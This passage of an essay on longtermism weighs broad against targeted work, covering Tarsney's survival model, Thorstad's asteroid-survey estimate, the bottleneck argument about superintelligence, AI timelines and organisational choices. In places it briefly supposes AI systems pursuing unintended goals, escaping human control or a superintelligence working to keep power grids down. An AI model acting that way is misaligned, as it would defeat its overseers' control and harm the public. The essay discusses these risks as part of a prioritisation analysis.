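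Beckstead still accepted some of this in 2017. He said it was harder to measure progress on AI or pandemics than on something like eradicating malaria. Broad work often gives good feedback on its early effects but very little on its later ones. A charity can find out within a year whether its pupils have learned to read, but not how their reading will affect people in the year 3000. Tracking asteroids avoids both problems, since astronomers can count the ones they have found and a large enough impact would clearly have permanent effects.

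### How long a rescue lasts

If we prevent extinction once, another danger may still kill us all a century later, and the first rescue will have gained us only a hundred years. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020) includes this possibility in a model that compares spending $1 million to help people who are alive now with spending it to reduce existential risk.

The second grant raises humanity's chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by a small amount, p. The difference it makes then lasts until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event. This could be a later catastrophe that would have destroyed us in any case, or the rise of another civilization that would have taken our place. If such events happen at an average rate of r per year, the difference lasts 1/r years on average. For a civilization that stays on Earth and produces value v each year, the grant is worth roughly

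p × v / r,

provided that the Earth remains habitable for long enough.

To find p, Tarsney assumes that if humanity spent all its working time for 1,000 years on survival alone, it could raise its chance of surviving by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that time, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this an extremely conservative lower bound.

*The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, as published in 2023, compares reducing existential risk with spending the million on vitamin A supplements, which would save about 333 lives. If humanity goes on to settle other stars, reducing existential risk is better as long as r is below about 0.000135 a year, which means the difference has to last about 7,400 years on average. The requirement is much harder to meet if we never leave Earth. In the 2020 version, which used a less demanding comparison with cash transfers to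 poor people, r had to be below about four in a hundred million in that case, so the difference had to last 25 million years.

These results depend heavily on p and v. If $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion improvement in our chance of survival, and the solar system eventually supports a hundred times as much value as it does today, the Earth-bound threshold rises to about 2% a year. The difference would need to last only 50 years.

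Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about the numbers, and the case for reducing existential risk becomes much stronger. In the 2020 version he assigns small probabilities to several favourable assumptions, including one in a thousand that we settle space and one in a million that each star could support an enormous population of simulated minds. The grant is then worth at least 14 billion times as much as the cash transfers. But nearly all of that value may depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Tarsney is uneasy about this, and anyone unwilling to base decisions on such tiny probabilities has a reason to doubt the result.

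Tarsney notes that the model could also describe attempts to make a lasting improvement in political institutions or moral values, so it isn't limited to targeted work. Suppose a political reform is 100 times easier to achieve than the gain in survival and, generously, that it is worth just as much for each year it lasts. If it lasts only a thousandth as long, then by the Earth-bound formula working on it is worth a tenth as much. In a civilization that is spreading through space, later years are worth far more than earlier ones, so how long the reform lasts matters even more. For some values of r, making nullifying events ten times as frequent divides the value of a project by about 10,000, so a reform that is easy to win but easy to reverse would do very badly.

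### Asteroids and blind children

If so much depends on effects lasting, there may be few projects whose far-future benefits we can count on. Thorstad (2021) argues in *The scope of longtermism* that such projects exist, but that there are fewer of them than many longtermists suppose. His best example is the Space Guard Survey, an American programme that mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million.

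Thorstad assumes that an asteroid of that size hits the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries, that an undetected impact has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and that at least 10¹³ future lives are at stake. He concludes that the survey cost about $7 per expected future life. But he seems to have left out the one-in-6,000 chance of an impact during the century. With that included, the expected number of lives is

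10¹³ × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,667,

and each costs about $42,000. That is more than the several thousand dollars it takes to save a life today. His conclusion can still be right if the future is larger. Greaves and Tarsney give 10¹⁶ lives as a typical low estimate, which would bring the cost down to $42.

Thorstad contrasts the survey with Beckstead's example of curing a child's blindness. He gives three reasons to doubt that the far-future benefits of the cure outweigh the immediate ones.

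Large effects often fade. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant economic differences between the areas that suffered most and least. If bombing on that scale has so little lasting effect, one child's career will probably have less.

Good and bad effects may also cancel out. The child could grow up to fight climate change or become one of the world's biggest polluters, and we have hardly any evidence about which is more likely.

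And donors can choose only among the options they know about. Thorstad imagines that there may be seventeen children whose treatment on exactly the right days would greatly improve the course of history, but no donor could find them.

The evidence from bombing is weaker than it looks, because comparing regions can't reveal an effect that the whole country shared. Thorstad also mentions possible exceptions, such as lower social trust in the parts of Africa that the slave trade hit hardest, though he notes that many such findings are controversial. His doubts are most convincing against broad work that provides many small, ordinary benefits.

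They also apply to much targeted work. The asteroid survey does well because scientists have evidence from past impacts and can predict orbits far ahead. Nobody has a comparable record for engineered pandemics or advanced AI, so the survey's success is only weak evidence that work on those risks will succeed.

Greaves and Tarsney reach a similar conclusion by separating two forms of longtermism. The minimal form holds that philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct far more resources to existential risks from technology. The expansive form holds that there are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, that far-future effects decide which option is best in nearly every choice we make, and that this would remain true even if more than half of the world's income went to such work. They argue that the usual case for longtermism supports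 only the minimal form. For example, someone could accept the argument for preventing pandemics without having any reason to think that better schools do much for people a million years from now.

This doesn't show that broad work has little long-run value, and Greaves and Tarsney think some of it is a promising way to reduce existential risk. One example is bringing every country's health system up to the minimum international standard, so that doctors can detect an outbreak wherever it starts. They are convinced by an estimate that this would save more expected lives per dollar than bed nets, even counting only its effect on the risk of extinction from pandemics.

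### Funding some of each

By 2020 longtermists disagreed about timing as well as breadth, and in September of that year Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours discussed the "varieties of longtermism" on its podcast. Some longtermists favour targeted work now and others favour broad work, while patient longtermists would rather invest their money for later altruists to spend. Greaves and Tarsney think more patient saving would be an improvement, since very few philanthropists do it. The risks are that somebody seizes the fund or that its future managers spend it badly.

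A dollar spent on one approach can't be spent on the other, but the world can fund both. If returns are logarithmic, a large budget is best divided among fields in proportion to their values of k. If broad and targeted work have equal values of k, they should end up with equal funding, and all new money should go to targeted work until it catches up. A small donor can't close the gap and should fund only one of the two. Ord gives similar advice about specific risks. According to the notes on his chapter, individuals and small groups will probably do best by concentrating on one risk.

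How soon targeted work would catch up depends on how effective it is now. Greaves and Tarsney suppose that the world spends about $1 billion a year on reducing existential risk, or 0.001% of its income. If an extra dollar there does ten times as much good as giving it to someone in extreme poverty, the best level of spending is about 0.25% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%.

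In the first case, the best opportunities for targeted work would run out fairly soon. Greaves and Tarsney describe a future where this has happened and the most effective remaining ways to reduce existential risk are things like good government, education and prosperity. A person could therefore agree with Ord about how to spend the next dollar and still favour broad work once the world had spent a few hundred billion more. Greaves and Tarsney also suggest trying several approaches, even if one looks much better at first, because we would learn from the results.

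The four critics of Ord's book recommend a mixture for a different reason. They don't trust anyone's estimates of unprecedented risks, so they would first make the supply of food, water, medicine and energy robust enough to survive almost any disaster, and then work on specific dangers. They don't say how much robustness is enough, so a funder following their advice wouldn't know when to start on the specific dangers.

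According to the notes, Ord prefers "knowledge and capacity building, over direct work" where the distant future is hard to predict. A funder could follow both this preference and his case for targeted work by training people to work on one specific danger.

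## Choosing between general capacity-building and AI safety work

Training people to work on AI safety looks targeted compared with teaching people to reason better in general, but broad compared with testing one chatbot for one fault. The same is true of many options longtermists now debate, so calling one of them "broad" isn't very informative unless we know which set of problems the speaker has in mind.

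### Broad among which problems?

Beckstead's 2017 test is to count the scenarios in which an action would help. We can apply it to the ways AI could go wrong, or to everything that threatens the long-run future. AI systems might pursue goals that nobody intended, criminals might use them to build weapons, and a small group might use them to seize power. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, deals mostly with the first of these.

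| Option | Across AI problems | Across the world's problems |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research on present models | Targeted | Targeted |
| AI legislation | Fairly broad: one law can cover several dangers | Targeted |
| Training AI safety researchers | Broad: they can switch to whichever AI problem matters most | Targeted |
| Societal resilience to AI | Broad | In between: hospitals that can cope with an AI-designed virus can also cope with a natural one |
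| Better forecasting and institutions | Broad | Broad |
| Economic growth | Unclear: it may bring better safeguards, but also earlier AI | Broad |

California's SB 53 is an example of the second row. According to a California Senate press release, the law makes large AI companies disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. Those incidents include AI-assisted weapons threats, major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The law covers several different AI dangers, but not risks unrelated to AI, such as asteroids.

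*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* supports the third row, using anecdotes and survey-style data to argue that fairly simple programmes reliably change people's careers. But trainees who are able to work on any AI problem can also join the companies creating those problems. Some critics find it plausible that such programmes have done more harm than good so far, by sending people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI.

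### The bottleneck argument

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, gave a reason to choose AI over everything else. He was replying to Beckstead's proposal that longtermists take broad work more seriously. His argument was roughly this:

1. Machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is largely inevitable.
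2. It will change the world's trajectory permanently, and we can see this coming, which is rare among trajectory changes.
3. So nearly all our influence on the far future has to pass through our influence on how superintelligence develops.
4. Malaria nets are unlikely to influence that more than direct work on AI risk does.

Someone had once told Muehlhauser that the nets would do more because of their ripple effects. He found this implausible, but admitted that nobody understood ripple effects well or knew how much research like his institute's would achieve. Beckstead replied that he had similar intuitions, though perhaps held somewhat less confidently.

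Step 4 needs separate support because broad work can also influence superintelligence. A government with good forecasters may realize sooner that an AI system is dangerous, and countries that trust each other may find it easier to agree on limits. In the email exchange Beckstead published in 2014, Karnofsky wondered whether a 1% better Earth would handle the transition 1% better.

Suppose that making the world 1% better would cut existential risk from AI by 1%, and that this risk is 10%. The improvement would then remove 0.1 percentage points of risk. But achieving it by raising everyone's income 1% would cost over $1 trillion a year. At that price, spending $100 million on general improvement would lower the probability of catastrophe by about one in ten million, and a targeted project with the same budget would only have to beat that. Karnofsky's reply shows that general competence matters,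 but to compete with targeted work, a broad project also needs a cheap way of improving the world or a focus on the abilities that matter most for AI.

Yudkowsky favoured direct work on AI, but he said in the 2013 discussion that he had also put some effort into the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches people to reason better. He did so because a shortage of good reasoners seemed to be holding back work on existential risk. The Center's leaders planned with that purpose in mind. He contrasted this with projects whose leaders are thinking about something else and can only hope for a useful side effect.

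Muehlhauser first wrote that a superintelligent "singleton", a single power that dominates the world, was largely inevitable. When a reader questioned this, he removed the word and said that his point didn't depend on it. But his point is weaker without that claim. If one system takes control of the world within a week, its builders' preparations matter far more than anything else. But if dozens of companies and countries develop powerful AI over several decades, courts, voters and diplomats will have many chances to correct mistakes. Vinding points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that AI could come to dominate the future without doing so soon or suddenly.

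In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) sees superintelligence, genetic engineering and geoengineering as cases of one recurring challenge, which is to benefit from a powerful technology while staying safe. If he is right, we will need the same abilities repeatedly. A defender of the bottleneck argument could answer that superintelligence will either meet the later challenges for us or leave us unable to meet them.

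### Can AI alignment wait, as the telephone could?

Beckstead's man in 1500 could leave the telephone to later generations because three conditions held. They fit AI alignment much less well.

*Future people will want safe AI, if it is possible.* This is mostly true, since hardly anyone wants to lose control of the machines they build. But people may disagree about whom an AI system should obey. A general planning a coup, for example, would want it to obey him.

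Researchers ten years from now will probably know more about alignment than we do, and they will have better AI to help them. But they may be too late, because somebody could build a dangerous system before anyone knows how to align it. If that system ends human control, there may be nobody left to benefit from better methods.

People can do more about AI risk directly now than in 2013, when researchers had no systems much like the ones they were worried about. Researchers can now run experiments on capable models, and legislators can regulate the companies that make them. Today's methods may still fail on superintelligence, so this work could achieve little, but that is a much weaker objection than saying there is nothing to do.

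The third condition fails, and the second carries little weight because of the deadline. The telephone story therefore gives us little reason to leave alignment to our successors. Leaving problems to them could still make sense for those that will arise only after superintelligence exists, such as how to govern distant star systems, as long as nobody makes irreversible decisions about them first.

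### Whether broad work arrives in time

Broad work can also come too late if its benefits take years to appear. Suppose that AI carries 10 percentage points of existential risk and everything else carries 5. A targeted project cuts the AI risk by 1%, or 0.10 points. A broad project with the same budget cuts every risk by 1%, but only the part of each risk that falls after the project has matured.

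If 80% of the other risk arrives later, the broad project removes 0.04 points of it. If 30% of the AI risk also arrives later, the broad project removes another 0.03 points, for a total of 0.07, and the targeted project is better. If 90% of the AI risk arrives later, the total is 0.13 and the broad project is better. The two projects are equally good when 60% of the AI risk arrives later.

The example favors broad work by assuming that general improvements reduce AI risk by as large a proportion as work designed for that purpose. If the broad project cuts risks by only 0.7% instead of 1%, it removes at most 0.098 points, even if all the AI risk arrives after it matures. That is less than the 0.1 points the targeted project removes. But targeted work takes time too, since a new researcher needs training. If a fifth of the AI risk arrives before the targeted project matures, that project removes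 only 0.08 points. A broad project that cuts risks by the full 1% then matches it if 40% of the AI risk arrives after the broad project matures.

A comment on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* responds to the claim that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade justifies what effective altruists now spend on it. Transformative AI means AI that changes society as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The commenter replied that whether the spending is justified depends on how likely such AI is to arrive after this decade, how much risk other catastrophes carry each year, and how much lasting damage they would do. The yearly risk from other catastrophes makes a large difference in the example above, because if AI were the only risk, the broad project could at best equal the targeted one.

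Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have not settled the choice between general capacity-building and AI safety work. 80,000 Hours thought in 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was plausible by 2030. It has since changed this to "within the next decade" and now considers 2030 to 2035 more likely than the years before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. Ord said in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, that transformative AI was likely a decade away.

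Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, recommends planning for a wide range of dates, with defences in case AI comes early and preparations that will help if it comes late. He thinks that people who already work on AI are hedging strongly against an early arrival. If so, the next person to join them might do more good with a project that takes ten years. MacAskill and Taylor (2026), in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, also dispute that we should concentrate on scenarios where AI comes soon.

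If advanced AI arrives soon, some kinds of broad work will be affected more than others. A school reform that begins with six-year-olds won't produce any government officials before 2040, but a forecasting team could be useful within a year. The danger may also come well after the technology does. If governments and companies take decades to adopt AI, as they did with electricity, slower projects will have more time to help.

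Other work may become more valuable because AI is coming. In the EA Forum discussion *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, one contributor gives the example of making it harder to buy ingredients for biological weapons. This helps only somewhat now, because most would-be attackers don't know how to make such weapons. If AI gives them the knowledge, controlling the ingredients becomes much more important. Contributors also argue that anyone who expects AI to solve every other problem should expect it to solve AI safety too.

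### What organizations have chosen

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, while also advising people on many others. In April 2025 it announced that it would put its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Its reasons were that AGI might come soon, that relatively few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence AI before laws and norms became fixed. It advised people in other fields to consider projects that produce results sooner.

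80,000 Hours defines this goal by how much a piece of work helps AI go better, not by how closely the work relates to AI, so biosecurity research can qualify if AI makes biological attacks easier.

80,000 Hours called the change a bet that might fail, and acknowledged that it would leave other causes more neglected. A critic complained that the organization was in effect declaring the search for the best causes finished. Arden Koehler replied for 80,000 Hours that everyone who wants to do good has to aim at some intermediate outcome. That is true, but some intermediate outcomes are easier to abandon than others. An organization that stops studying other causes will find it harder to notice if one of them becomes a higher priority than AI.

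Large funders can support both kinds of work. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funds both AI safety work and efforts to increase economic growth. In March 2025 it announced a fund that would spend $120 million over three years on growth and scientific progress. The fund doesn't show that Open Philanthropy expects growth to improve the far future, since higher living standards are worth funding for their own sake.

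Beckstead's career has moved further towards AI. He left Open Philanthropy in 2021 to run the FTX Future Fund, resigned when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a year later, and then worked on policy at the Center for AI Safety. He co-founded the Secure AI Project and is now its chief executive. A California Assembly analysis lists the project among the sponsors of SB 53. In *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*, published by Steyer's campaign, Beckstead praises Steyer for supporting minimum safety standards and mandatory safety tests before companies release AI products.

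His current work is targeted in that it focuses on AI, but fairly broad in the range of AI problems it addresses. It also depends on legislators, who can weaken a bill in every respect at once. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to the Assembly analysis.

### Lasting changes that people can name

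In 2013 Beckstead argued that broad work might be the best way to produce small lasting improvements, because nobody could list them in advance. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) attempts such a list. It suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. It also suggests that all major new laws and institutions expire after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless legislators renew them. The countries that founded the satellite network Intelsat began with temporary agreements, which helped persuade others to join.

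The renewal rule is fairly broad, since it could help correct mistakes in any area of law. But the space clause is targeted by all of Beckstead's tests, and its main purpose isn't to prevent extinction. So someone who cares about improving the future as well as saving it doesn't have to favour broad work. Forethought warns that it has not examined its ideas deeply and that many may be misguided or even harmful.

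The essay also recommends some much broader work, such as using AI to improve collective reasoning. AI could check facts, make forecasts, advise politicians and help countries negotiate. An independent agency could rate AI models by how well they help users form accurate beliefs. In his discussion with Wiblin, Beckstead left open the question of how to help people choose well at critical moments. These tools are one answer, and people could start using them before the most important decisions about AI. The tools could also do harm by persuading people of falsehoods or producing too many plausible arguments for anyone to check. Forethought guesses that people are more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much.

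It supports cross-cutting work with a simple model. Suppose the future's value is the product of five independent factors, such as how well we govern space and treat digital minds, and each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Each averages 0.5, so the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. Because the factors multiply, a value near zero for any one brings the future's value near zero. For the same reason, an improvement spread over all five is worth more than the same total improvement to one.

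Spreading the improvement across factors has only a small advantage, however. Raising one factor's average by 0.1 increases the expected value to 0.0375, while raising all five by 0.02 increases it to about 0.0380. Broad work does far better only if it improves every factor by nearly as much as targeted work improves one. For example, raising all five by 0.1 would give about 0.078. The practical question is therefore how much a forecasting tool, say, would improve decisions about space, digital minds and everything else.

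### Resilience

Societal resilience means society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever AI systems or their users do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They regard alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Even if one company aligns its model perfectly, an attacker can use somebody else's.

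Kapoor and colleagues also expect human and organizational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. On this view, institutions have time to adapt, and much of the danger depends on how well they adapt. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* adds that even a perfectly aligned system could do serious harm in legal systems and economies unprepared for it.

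The evidence that resilience is neglected is less clear. According to Noema, institutional preparation receives a tiny fraction of what companies spend on making AI more capable. But alignment research also receives a small fraction of that, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two needs money more. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. When OpenAI first announced that sum in October 2025, it was for health research as well as AI resilience, and it is a commitment rather than money already spent. Even a modest share would make resilience much less neglected, though perhaps only the kinds the foundation chooses to fund.

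Critical infrastructure is one place where more work seems useful. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. A power company that keeps the ability to run its grid by hand can recover from a faulty AI system, a cyberattack or an ordinary software bug. It would be much less likely to recover if a superintelligence were trying to keep the power off.
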